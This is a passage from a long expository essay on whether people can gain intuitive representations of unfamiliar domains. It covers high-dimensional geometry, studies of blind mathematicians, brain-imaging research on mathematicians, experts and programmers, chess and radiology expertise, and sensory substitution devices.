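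### A ball that outgrows its box

A square box of side 4 has a circle of radius 1 in each corner, and a smaller circle just fits in the gap in the middle. The centre of each corner circle is 1 across and 1 up or down from the middle of the box, so it is √2 away. The corner circle takes up 1 of that distance, which leaves the small circle a radius of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In three dimensions, the box is a cube with eight balls of radius 1 in its corners. Their centres are √3 from the middle, so the ball in the gap has a radius of √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

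Every extra dimension puts another 1 under the square root, so in n dimensions the middle ball has a radius of √n − 1. In four dimensions it's as big as the corner balls. In nine dimensions its radius is 2 and it touches every face of the box. In ten dimensions its radius is about 2.16 and it sticks out of the box, although the corner balls are all still inside.

The extra room comes from the corners. The mathematician Henry Cohn points out in his lecture *Higher dimensions* that a cube of side 1 in a million dimensions has opposite corners 1,000 units apart. As the number of dimensions grows, the corners of our box move away from the middle and the corner balls go with them, but the faces stay 2 units away. The centre of each face is √n from the centres of the nearest corner balls, the same distance as from the middle of the box, so the gap there is as big as the one in the middle and the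 middle ball can grow into it.

### A volume that rises and then shrinks

The second problem is finding the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Tang (2024) gives the formula in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, as π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1), where Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. Adding two dimensions multiplies the volume by 2π and divides it by the new number of dimensions. Since 2π is about 6.28, the volume grows if the new number is six or fewer and shrinks if it is larger.

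| Dimensions | Radius of the ball in the middle of the box | Volume of a ball of radius 1 | Share of the cube around that ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 3.14 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 4.19 | 52% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.93 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 5.26 | 16% |
| 6 | 1.45 | 5.17 | 8% |
| 9 | 2.00 | 3.30 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 2.16 | 2.55 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 3.47 | 0.026 | 0.0000025% |

The peak at five dimensions depends partly on the radius. For balls of radius 2 it comes at 24 dimensions, because areas and volumes are in different units and can't be compared directly. The last column avoids this problem by comparing a ball with a cube in the same space. Kun (2016), in *Big dimensions and what you can do about it*, estimated these shares by picking random points in the cube and counting how many landed in the ball. In two and three dimensions he got about 79% and 52%. In twenty dimensions, a run of a million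 points had no hits and a run of two million had one, which was lucky because the true share is about one in 40 million.

This also helps with the first problem. The box of side 4 splits into cubes of side 2, one around each corner ball, so the last column also gives the share of the box that the corner balls fill. In ten dimensions, the 1,024 corner balls together fill a quarter of one per cent of the box. In nine dimensions, the middle ball has as much volume as all 512 corner balls combined. Above about 1,200 dimensions, it has more volume than the box.

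### Ways of working without a picture

Cohn wishes he could visualise a thousand dimensions but doesn't believe any human can. He recommends algebra, where a higher dimension is just another variable. A lesson published by Nagwa, an education company, compares this kind of reasoning to a pilot flying through clouds on instruments. We used coordinates to find the radius of the middle ball without any picture, and we only had to look at one of the 1,024 corner balls because they are all alike by symmetry. But the calculation gives no feeling for why the middle ball sticks out.

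A slice gives a better picture. Cutting the ten-dimensional box through its middle and keeping only three of the ten directions produces an ordinary cube of side 4. The corner balls have radius 1 and their centres are about 2.65 units from the slice, so it misses them all. The slice shows a cube with only the middle ball in it, which has radius 2.16 and bulges out through all six faces. This picture is accurate and easy to visualise, but it leaves out the corner balls, so it doesn't show what holds the middle ball in place.

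The University of Sydney's *Why you cant tie knots in four dimensions* (2026) treats four-dimensional space as a film whose frames are three-dimensional slices. If a horizontal piece of rope lies in front of a vertical one, it can move into a later frame where the vertical piece is absent, slide past that piece's position, and return to the original frame behind it. Any knot in a rope can therefore be undone in four dimensions, though one can still knot a surface such as a balloon. The online post *Visualizing in 5 dimensions* adds a fifth dimension by letting the whole film change over a second kind of time.

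Probability is less obviously a way of seeing, but it explains the two problems best. The blog post *Intuitive crutches for higher dimensional thinking* (임은천, 2015) reposts a question from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, along with Terence Tao's answer. Tao says he can't help much with high-dimensional topology, which isn't his field. For the geometry, he treats a point as the state of a system with many parts. A one-megapixel image, for example, is a single point in a million-dimensional space, and changing the image moves the point. A long series of random trials is also a single point.

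We can apply this to our box by drawing ten random numbers between −2 and 2 as the coordinates of a point. The squares of these numbers average 4/3, so the point is typically about √(10 × 4/3) ≈ 3.65 units from the middle, while the centre of a face is only 2 units away. With more dimensions, the law of large numbers brings the average of the squares closer to 4/3, so the distances of nearly all points from the middle differ by a smaller and smaller percentage. Tao uses the same law to explain why most of a ball's volume is near its surface. Cohn derives this more briefly by noting that shrinking an n-dimensional ball to 90% of its radius leaves 0.9^n of its volume, which in 1,000 dimensions is a decimal with 45 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Someone who expects the average of many die rolls to settle down will find these results natural without picturing ten dimensions.

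Mathematicians also use pictures that they know are wrong. A passage quoted in *Why do 3D mental pictures usually suffice for high-dimensional geometry?* calls it the "dirty little secret of advanced geometry" that these pictures have two or at most three dimensions. Cohn's lecture gives a good example of why they often suffice. Suppose someone puts coins of equal size on a table until no more will fit. Every point of the table must then be less than two coin radii from the centre of some coin, or another coin could go there. Coins with twice the radius on the same centres would therefore cover the whole table. Doubling the radius multiplies the area by four, so the original coins cover at least a quarter of the table. In n dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2^n, so balls packed in this way fill at least 1/2^n of the space. The argument still holds in a million dimensions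 because it depends only on distances and scaling, which work the same way there. Mathematicians need to know which parts of a picture they can trust like this, since a table of coins is otherwise a poor likeness of a million-dimensional space.

### What mathematicians report about their own minds

In 1945 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard published a survey of how mathematicians and scientists think. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2017) quotes its best-known reply, from Albert Einstein, who said that he thought in signs and more or less clear images that he could reproduce and combine at will. Einstein believed that he didn't think in words, but we can't tell from this description what the images contained, or whether he reasoned with them or they merely accompanied his reasoning.

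In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston describes the mind as a set of separate, powerful facilities that exchange information only loosely. They include language, spatial and motion sense, logic, intuition, and a sense of process and time. He notes that time is just another dimension in mathematics but is psychologically very different, which fits the usefulness of films. He also writes that people think better about spatial structures when they imagine them as large, and that they're bad at turning an inner picture into a drawing, so mathematicians have better figures in their heads than in their papers. These facilities resemble the modules that Yudkowsky and Sotala want to add to a machine, except that everybody already has them.

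Thurston spent years building an intuition for hyperbolic three-manifolds, a kind of curved three-dimensional space. When he presented a major proof about them at a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand. For other parts, the reverse was true. Greater capacity could not explain this, because the group with more of it should have been quicker on both. Each group evidently had ready-made ways of thinking that the other lacked. But Thurston was recalling this more than ten years later, nobody timed the explanations, and some of the difference may be that each group knew more of the relevant theorems.

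There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this essay. Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote him often forget this. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, contrast his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who describe their practice very differently. Thurston himself wrote that it is hard to be fully aware of one's own understanding.

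The feeling of having seen an answer can also be wrong. In Emacspeak's *Thinking Of Mathematics*, the author, who is blind, describes often falling into "false illumination", the belief that a problem is solved when it isn't, and blames this on things like missing part of the problem. Sighted people make the same mistake. A report that an answer came in a flash is therefore weak evidence about how the mind reached it and no evidence that the answer is right.

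### Blind geometers and a sphere turned inside out

Blind mathematicians can help show whether geometrical insight depends on eyesight. Bernard Morin, who was completely blind by age six, worked on how to turn a sphere inside out. The surface may pass through itself but not tear or crease. Stephen Smale proved in 1959 that this is possible, but his proof was too complicated to use as step-by-step instructions. According to *The World of Blind Mathematicians* (*Notices of the AMS*, 2002), Morin developed his method with ideas from Arnold Shapiro and the physicist Marcel Froissart, and first presented it in 1967. He made clay models of the intermediate stages by touch so that a sighted colleague could draw them.

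Photographs of these models led to wire models, and measurements of those led to a computer-animated film in 1976. Morin had two versions of his method and didn't know which one the film showed. He asked colleagues who had watched it, and none could tell him. Seeing the shapes wasn't enough for them to take in how the shapes changed.

Morin distinguished a "time-like" imagination, which goes through a series of steps and suits long calculations, from a "space-like" one, which takes in information all at once. He said he had never been good at computing, but he excelled at the second kind. This resembles the difference between working something out and having a native representation of it. A colleague who had needed a long calculation to check a plus or minus sign in Morin's thesis asked how he had found it, and Morin answered that he had felt "the weight of the thing". He thought his spatial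 imagination came from handling objects, which would explain why he could move in his mind from the outside of a surface to the inside, while a sighted person tends to see only the outside. The mathematician Alexei Sossinski similarly says that the retina receives a flat image of the world, while touch gives a blind person an undistorted three-dimensional intuition.

Other blind mathematicians describe different experiences. Emmanuel Giroux, a geometer, said that pictures are a way of representing mathematical objects but not of thinking about them. Louis Antoine discovered a necklace-like set of points from which one can construct a strange sphere, and told Morin that he couldn't visualise the sphere. Lawrence Baggett, who works in analysis, says that he has never been very good at geometry, though he doesn't see why eyesight should make a four-dimensional sphere any easier to visualise.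 Most blind mathematicians have worked in geometry, but this doesn't prove that blindness helps. Some may have chosen it because, as Giroux points out, long calculations are hard to keep track of in Braille, whereas in geometry one can keep the information in mind.

Their success shows that people can form powerful spatial representations without sight. But Morin's sphere turns inside out in ordinary three-dimensional space, which he had known by touch all his life, so it isn't evidence that anyone can do the same in ten dimensions.

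### Mathematicians in a brain scanner

Brain imaging doesn't depend on what people say about their own thoughts. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing from the humanities and social sciences. Participants heard short statements, thought about each for four seconds, and then classified it as true, false or meaningless. The mathematical statements came from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and the others were about general knowledge, such as how ancient Greece treated debtors.

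The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general ones right. The comparison group got 64% of the general statements right but only 37% of the mathematical ones, where guessing would give 33%. In the mathematicians, statements from all four fields activated the same network in the frontal, parietal and lower temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. This network lay largely outside the areas for language and general knowledge, and overlapped with the areas that both groups used for numbers and formulas. Geometry produced only a little extra activity, and so did statements that the mathematicians found easy to visualise.

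Difficulty alone can't explain why these areas are more active for mathematics. Amalric and Dehaene compared the mathematical statements people found easy with the nonmathematical statements they found difficult, and the areas were still more active for the mathematical ones. Algebra used nearly the same areas as geometry, so the study gives little support to the idea that geometers develop something like a separate sense for geometry.

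The task limits what one can conclude. The mathematicians were good at telling meaningful statements from meaningless ones but much weaker at telling true from false, so they weren't simply reading off answers. Judging a statement in four seconds may also depend more on recalling theorems than on exploring a space. And the location of brain activity doesn't reveal the form of the information there, so a mathematician picturing a shape and one manipulating symbols could produce much the same scan. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* reports that areas involved in calculation also become more active as a sequence of sounds becomes more complex, although such sequences contain no geometry.

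Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, gave the task to three blind mathematicians, one blind from birth and two from childhood. The blind mathematicians used the same network as the sighted group, so it can develop without visual experience. They also showed activity in the occipital cortex, which normally handles vision. The team suggests that either blind mathematicians use mental imagery or their visual cortex has taken on a new function. The first would mean that an old module is doing its usual work on unusual material, and the second that the brain can use a module for something else. Three people are too few to show which explanation is right. Occipital activity isn't limited to advanced mathematics, though, since Crollen, Lazzouni and colleagues (2019), in *Recruitment of the occipital cortex by arithmetic processing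 follows computational bias*, studied it in people blind from birth doing simple subtraction.

Greater memory capacity is another possible explanation. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of research on the senses and cognitive development, mentions the suggestion that blind people compensate with better working memory for sounds when they handle numbers. Pontryagin, a blind topologist, was famous for memorising complicated expressions without notes.

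Other groups have compared mathematicians with non-mathematicians but measured different things. *Mathematical expertise modulates the architecture of dorsal and cortico-thalamic white matter tracts* (Jeon, Kuhl and Friederici, 2019) traced the fibres that connect brain areas. *Resting-State Functional Connectivity in Mathematical Expertise* found stronger links in mathematicians between the frontal lobes and deeper structures, and suggests that experts retrieve stored chunks and patterns. These results are compatible with Amalric and Dehaene's but don't replicate them. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari says it isn't known whether advanced training changes how people do arithmetic or whether arithmetic lays the foundation for advanced mathematics. He suggests teaching advanced concepts to non-mathematicians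 to see what changes.

### Whether any of this is a native representation

Mathematicians can answer some questions about high-dimensional spaces quickly. Someone who has learned to think of a point as a series of random trials can tell immediately that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface, and Tao says that with enough theory and practice this kind of intuition merges with spatial intuition. That looks like a native representation of one relation. It also looks like what Bob does when he puts the numbers from 1 to 9 in a square, because the mathematician, like Bob, translates the problem into a form that the mind already handles well, and neither needs a bigger memory to do it.

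But each translation makes only some relations easy to see. The slice shows that the middle ball sticks out, and the random trials explain why the box has so much room, but neither does both. A mathematician has to choose between them and remember where each one misleads. A native representation should make this deliberate reasoning unnecessary.

The packing of balls gives the clearest comparison. In ordinary space, people could see the best way to stack oranges centuries before mathematicians had a proof, in 2005. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 which packing is best in eight dimensions, and she and four colleagues then settled the case of 24. Both packings are extremely symmetrical, and mathematicians had known of them long before. For a million dimensions, Cohn says, nobody knows whether the best packing is orderly like a crystal or disordered like a lump of dirt. The problem may be so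 irregular that no representation would make the answer visible. But if experts could see a million-dimensional space the way a greengrocer sees a pile of oranges, we would expect them to have at least a guess.

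## Comparisons of experts and novices in chess, radiology, reading and programming

Chess masters and radiologists often say that they see an answer before they have worked it out. Psychologists can test this by giving experts and novices the same material for the same few seconds. An expert's advantage could come from the chunking that helped people memorise scrambled letters, or from perceptual learning, in which practice changes what a person picks up from the senses, as when a birdwatcher begins to hear two songs where they used to hear one. Either kind of learning might give people a native representation of a subject that evolution didn't prepare them for.

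### Five seconds with a chess position

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players think. He found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or fewer, but spend their time on better ones. He said that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

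In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then set up as much of it as possible from memory. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

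A master with a better general memory should have kept the lead on the scattered boards, so losing it is strong evidence that memory capacity does not explain chess skill. Chase and Simon concluded that the master could hold only about five items at once, like everybody else, but that each item was a familiar group of four or five pieces.

Recognising the game hardly improved the master's recall, which suggests that he was not remembering whole games instead of groups of pieces. In a further test, he recognised four of nine positions, always within a second, and placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four, compared with 79% in the others.

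It's harder to tell whether players see the pieces in groups or only remember them that way. Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view and let them glance back at it as often as they liked. The pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, and the pauses were distributed much as they were when players worked from memory. This suggests that players already take in the groups when they look. But they still had to remember the pieces while turning from one board to the other, so the task doesn't completely separate seeing from remembering.

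Some findings make chess chunks look less like a new sense. Players recall mirrored positions less well, which suggests that chunks are tied to particular squares, whereas people recognise a cup wherever it stands. The comparison is a little unfair, because a chess pattern can change its meaning when it moves to the other side of the board. Chess skill is also narrow. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes work by Merim Bilalić and colleagues, who found that players recalled positions and solved problems much better in the openings they specialised in. Outside her own openings, a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that Kasparov has a visual cortex but no chess cortex.

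### What remains on a scrambled board

Chess experts keep some of their memory advantage on random boards, although textbooks often said they lose all of it. Gobet and Simon's *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would happen less than twice in a thousand. The one exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had a single master.

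A chess player rated 400 points higher than another can expect to recall about five more pieces from a real position, but only one more from a random one. Gobet and Simon think stronger players keep this small advantage on random positions because a few familiar patterns, or chunks, turn up by accident, and stronger players know more of them. In their computer simulations, a program recalled more of the random positions as it learned more chunks. Masters may also know the board itself better. For example, they may know that a1 and c2 are a knight's move apart, and use this to remember two pieces that would never stand there in a game.

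Gobet and Simon point out that studies have not found chess players to have better general memories, though a slight advantage of that kind would be another possible explanation for the extra piece. In 1927, three Russian psychologists gave top masters a range of tests, and the masters did better than other people only when the material came from chess. At least one strong player, who was also a memory expert, is an exception, but he seems to be unusual.

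Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same pattern outside chess. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments, which covered fields including music, sport and programming. The average correlation between skill and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that researchers may not have published. At 0.29, skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall. For programmers who saw the lines of a program in random order, the uncorrected correlation was 0.36.

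Chunking theory has also had to change. According to *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, parts of the original theory were wrong, because masters can recall several boards, and doing another task before recall disturbs their memory surprisingly little. If they held only a few labels in short-term memory, the second task should have pushed the labels out. Masters apparently use long-term memory much faster than Chase and Simon assumed. As with the person who renames groups of binary digits, we could say that practice gives masters a larger working memory for chess alone, or that it gives them a better way to represent chess positions. Both descriptions fit the results, but the experiments rule out a larger memory that works for everything.

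### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists have to judge an image rather than recall it, and their first impressions can be surprisingly good. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists a set of normal and abnormal chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each, too short to move their eyes around the picture. The radiologists picked out 70% of the abnormal ones, compared with 97% when they could look for as long as they wanted. Later researchers did similar experiments with mammograms and called the first impression the "gist" of an abnormality.

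*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* compares radiologists' judgements after half a second with first impressions from a longer look. Extra time made no dramatic difference to the radiologists' gist judgements. People without training did no better than guessing, even with no time limit, whereas on the universality view a patient novice should catch up with an expert. The novices might have done better with a textbook, since they had no way to learn what to look for.

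The gist doesn't seem to depend on spotting a tumour. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists mammograms that had been reported as normal, from women later found to have breast cancer. Some of these images had no visible signs of cancer even in hindsight, but the radiologists could still tell them from healthy women's mammograms at better than chance. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests that there are two kinds of gist. One is a fast impression of where a lesion is, and the other comes from the texture of the whole breast. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* gives some support for the second kind, as software used features of whole images to predict radiologists'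 first impressions.

This looks like a native representation that practice produced without anyone planning it, but a weak one. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists judged the same mammograms on two occasions, seeing each one for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough to meet the minimum standard for reliability. Agreement between radiologists was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas people glancing at a photograph of a cat would hardly ever disagree that it is a cat. By the standard formula, the average of all 39 radiologists' impressions would have a reliability of about 0.95, so a study can find a clear signal in a group even when each radiologist's impression is unreliable.

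### How reading changes the visual system

Reading is a much better example of a native representation. A literate person who sees the word "red" printed in blue ink takes longer to name the ink colour, because the word is hard not to read. Yet most people could not read until the last few generations. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) points out that the brain therefore can't have evolved circuits for reading.

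A person can lose the ability to read without losing other abilities. In 1892 the neurologist Jules Déjerine described a patient, Monsieur C., who could no longer read after damage to the lower back part of his brain, although he could still write and had no other cognitive problem (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015, *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*). Researchers now call part of this region the visual word form area. It looks like one of the specialised modules that Bostrom infers from narrow disabilities, except that people acquire it at school.

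Dehaene proposes that reading recycles cortex that evolved to recognise other things. In 2010 he and his colleagues scanned 63 adults, of whom ten couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better people could read, the more strongly this area responded to writing. It responded slightly less to faces in good readers, as though words and faces competed for space. Most of the changes appeared even in people who had learned as adults.

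Comparing people who can and can't read is fairer than most studies of experts, because people who can't read have usually missed school and rarely chose not to learn. But school teaches many other things too, so it helps to study the same people as they learn. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. Within months, a region that responded to words appeared. It formed mostly in places that had responded weakly to pictures of tools, and these places kept that response while developing a stronger one to words. Reading therefore seems to use parts of the visual system that have little other use, without displacing other abilities. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*,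 found changes in the visual system's connections in adults in India after six months of reading lessons.

None of this requires more neurons. The review *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a comparison of the brains of men with at most four years of school and men with at least eight. The two groups had similar numbers of neurons in the hippocampal region. The comparison covered only that region, which is not the one used for reading words, so we can infer little from it about capacity elsewhere.

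Reading shows that a general learner can acquire a native representation, even in adulthood. But letters are small arrangements of lines, which the visual system already handles well, so the results on reading also fit the view that practice helps most where an inborn module can take over. They don't show that people could acquire one for a subject that vision doesn't suit.

### Training perception in a few hours

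Philip Kellman, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has tried to produce perceptual learning in hours instead of years. In his algebra course, students see an equation, choose which of several others is a correct rearrangement of it, find out at once whether they were right, and move on to the next. Afterwards, students solved equations much faster, although they hadn't practised solving them. Kellman and colleagues also had medical students sort pictures of diseased tissue, and the students got better at classifying new pictures.

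Talent can't explain these gains, because each student takes the tests before and after training. Some of the improvement may come from taking a test twice, as in the hypercube experiments. Kellman's students become fluent in seeing one step, but they still have to work out which steps to take.

### Programmers in a brain scanner

Programming is the closest human test of a code sense, since some people spend decades reading code for a living. If practice could create a module for code as it does for words, we might expect experienced programmers to have a brain region that responds specifically to code.

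In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020), 24 people read short programs in Python and 19 read programs in ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures instead of text. They predicted what each program would do. They also solved the same problems written as ordinary sentences, so that the researchers could separate reading code from doing the sums or following the steps it describes.

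Code strongly activated the multiple demand system, a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that people use for many kinds of difficult task. The activity was stronger for code than for the matching sentences, even though the sentences generally took people longer. Language areas responded weakly to Python and hardly at all to ScratchJr. No part of the multiple demand system was specialised for code, and the only candidates the researchers found outside it were visual areas, which probably responded to ScratchJr's colourful pictures. Better programmers didn't show a different pattern, although the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

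Ivanova and colleagues suggest that specialisation might need more experience than their Python group had, which was about six years of programming on average. The 15 programmers in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* averaged 11 years, and the brain network they used for code still overlapped most with the one for formal logic. Software could tell from the activity in this network whether a programmer was reading a loop, which repeats a step, or a condition, which checks whether something is true. It was right about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. The network therefore holds some information about the code and isn't just active because the task is hard.

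Ikutani, Kubo and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code*, found that programmers with higher ratings in an online contest were better at recognizing what kind of program they were looking at. They scanned the brains of 30 Java programmers, ten from the top fifth of the contest's rankings, ten from the middle and ten novices. Each programmer looked at a program of about 26 lines for ten seconds and then said which of four kinds it was, such as one that sorts data or one that searches through it. On average they were right 76% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

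Ikutani and colleagues then trained software to identify the kind of program from programmers' brain activity. In seven regions across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, it was more accurate for better programmers. It also worked in early visual areas, but skill made no difference there. Different kinds of program evidently look slightly different on the page to everyone, and experts make more use of those differences in later processing.

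The strongest correlation between skill and the software's accuracy was 0.79, but this probably overstates the effect, because the researchers searched the whole brain for places where the correlation was high. The software may also have detected the programmers' conclusions rather than how they reached them, since a programmer who recognises a sorting program is thinking about sorting and one who gets it wrong is not. Another result is harder to explain this way. In an area on the left side of the brain, the software could distinguish between different methods, such as two ways of sorting, and did so better for people who were better at the task, even though nobody had asked the programmers to tell these methods apart during the scan.

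These results are consistent with those of Ivanova and colleagues, because general reasoning regions could come to hold more precise information about code without becoming specialised for it. But the code sense that Yudkowsky proposed would process code in place of general reasoning, and so far no one has found a brain that does this.

Programmers do learn to notice some features of code quickly. Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses*, measured electrical activity in the brains of 62 Python programmers as they read lines of code. Lines that broke the rules of the language produced a distinctive response 0.5 to 0.8 seconds after they appeared, and better programmers were more sensitive to these errors. Lines that followed the rules but made little sense produced a different, slightly earlier response. The mistake in the rainfall function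 would probably trigger neither response, because the line is correct Python, looks sensible, and is wrong only because of what the rest of the program needs.

### Before and after a first programming course

All of these studies compare people who already differ. For *Learning to program "recycles" preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms* (2025), Yun-Fei Liu and Marina Bedny scanned the same 22 students before and after a one-semester Python course. After the course, reading Python activated a reasoning network in the frontal and parietal lobes. The students had already used that network before the course when they read plain-English descriptions of the same kinds of program. Its patterns of activity distinguished loops from conditions before and after the course, and the patterns from the two scans were partly similar.

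Learning Python therefore seems to have attached a new notation to a representation the students already had. Something similar happened when people learned to match tones to positions on a screen and could then recognise rotated patterns in them. Learning to read, by contrast, changes what a brain region responds to.

Bedny told Rosen (2025), in *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program*, that people "might even be born with" the ability to code. The study can't show this, because university students have already had at least twelve years of school, with plenty of practice in following instructions and doing mathematics. The test was also simple. It compared loops with conditions, and anyone who can follow a recipe understands "stir until smooth" and "if it's too dry, add water". The course may have changed much that this comparison would miss, and a semester is very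 little practice compared with the years that chess masters put in.

### Whether the experts were different to begin with

People choose what to become expert in, and they tend to persist with what comes easily. A chess master may have had an unusual talent for spatial patterns at age six that tests of general ability wouldn't necessarily detect. Masters' poor recall of random boards shows that they don't have an exceptional memory for arrangements of pieces, but an average person still might not be able to become a master with the same practice.

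Researchers can't randomly assign children to ten years of chess or programming, so they have to rely on cases where selection matters less. Reading is the best evidence that ordinary people can acquire a native representation, because nearly everyone who goes to school learns to read. Chess and radiology are weaker evidence for this, but they show more clearly that skill can improve enormously without a better general memory. Programming is the weakest evidence so far. Scanning the same programmers every year or two over the first decade of their careers would test whether a brain region for code ever appears.

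### Subjects that practice doesn't make visible

Years of practice don't always give people intuitions they can trust. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters' good intuitions, tried to work out when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that the subject must have regularities a person could use, and that the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They thought stock picking and long-term political forecasting usually lacked regularities of this kind.

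The two conditions help sort the cases above. A random chessboard has almost no regularities, and a player rated 400 points higher recalls only about one more piece from it. Mammograms have regularities, but untrained people who look at them get no feedback. Four-dimensional mazes have regularities and gave people feedback, so a few hours may have been too little practice. Even in chess, human players had not discovered every concept through practice, since grandmasters have learned unfamiliar ones taken from the chess program AlphaZero.

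Some subjects have exact rules and still seem closed to this kind of learning. The number 8,633 is 89 × 97, while 8,641 is prime, meaning that nothing divides it except 1 and itself. A number's last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides it, and the sum of its digits shows whether 3 does. The digits help little with larger factors, so people have to try one division after another or remember the answer. Someone could memorise every prime below 10,000, much as a chess player memorises positions, but would still have to divide 1,000,003 by the smaller ones in turn to find out that it is prime. Computers can quickly check whether a very large number is prime, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of one that isn't, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on this.

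## Trials of devices that add or replace a sense

Radiologists and chess masters learn to get more out of their natural senses, but devices can also supply signals those senses miss. A talking clock gives a blind person a new channel for information that other people get by looking. A Geiger counter provides new information by making radiation audible, which no human sense can detect. The square in the game of fifteen gave Bob the same numbers in a better format. A sense for code would also have to change the format of a person's thinking, but most device trials test a new channel or new information.

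### Pictures on the skin and in sound

Sensory substitution delivers information from one sense through another. The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita published the best-known early experiment in 1969. According to *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, he seated blind volunteers in a converted dental chair with a grid of 400 Teflon tips at their backs. A camera filmed objects in front of the chair, and the tips poked the volunteer's back in the pattern of the image. Over days of training, people learned to tell horizontal lines from vertical and diagonal ones, and more advanced users could recognise simple objects and even faces. *The Sound of Vision Project* notes that users came to feel the sensations as coming from their surroundings instead of the chair, but only if they trained actively. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired*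 reports that the skin of the back couldn't handle the resolution and that outdoor scenes easily overloaded users.

A later version, the BrainPort, delivers the image to the tongue as weak electric currents, again at 400 points. *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently of visual pathway* describes training in shapes, letters, words and moving about, given in five three-hour sessions within two weeks.

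So few points can't show much detail. Someone with normal (20/20) sight can make out strokes a sixtieth of a degree wide on an eye chart. If the camera takes in 40 degrees, each of the grid's 20 columns covers two degrees, so the user needs letters about 120 times as large. Zooming in until a column covers a sixth of a degree would give an acuity of about 20/200, which is still legally blind in the United States. But the whole view would then be little more than three degrees wide, about the width of two fingers at arm's length.

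The vOICe, a program by the Dutch engineer Peter Meijer, turns images into sound. It scans a picture from left to right, giving higher points a higher pitch and brighter points a louder sound. In *How well do you see what you hear?* (2013), Haigh, Brown and colleagues tested the acuity of blindfolded sighted people who had never used the program. They did far better than guessing on the first test and improved on the second. People with more musical training tended to do better, which suggests that beginners rely on hearing rather than anything like sight. In 2012 Ella Striem-Amit, Amir Amedi and a colleague found that some experienced users who had been blind from birth had acuity better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness.

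Retinal implants send visual information along the usual route, from the retina to the brain. In a trial that Frank Holz and colleagues published in October 2025, 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration received a chip with 378 light-sensitive points under the retina. A year later, 26 of the 32 people tested could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before. The glasses that send images to the chip can enlarge them, which helps explain how people could read with so few points.

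### Whether users see or read

Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, argue that researchers have been too quick to describe the use of substitution devices as seeing. Users can do things they couldn't do without the devices, and reach a reasonable level with the tongue display after about eight hours. But they are slower and less accurate than people using an ordinary sense, and have to make more effort. Nobody had shown that they can follow several objects at once, as sighted people do. Philosophers have also relied heavily on the account of one user, himself a philosophy student, who described how the vibrations stopped feeling as if they were on his back.

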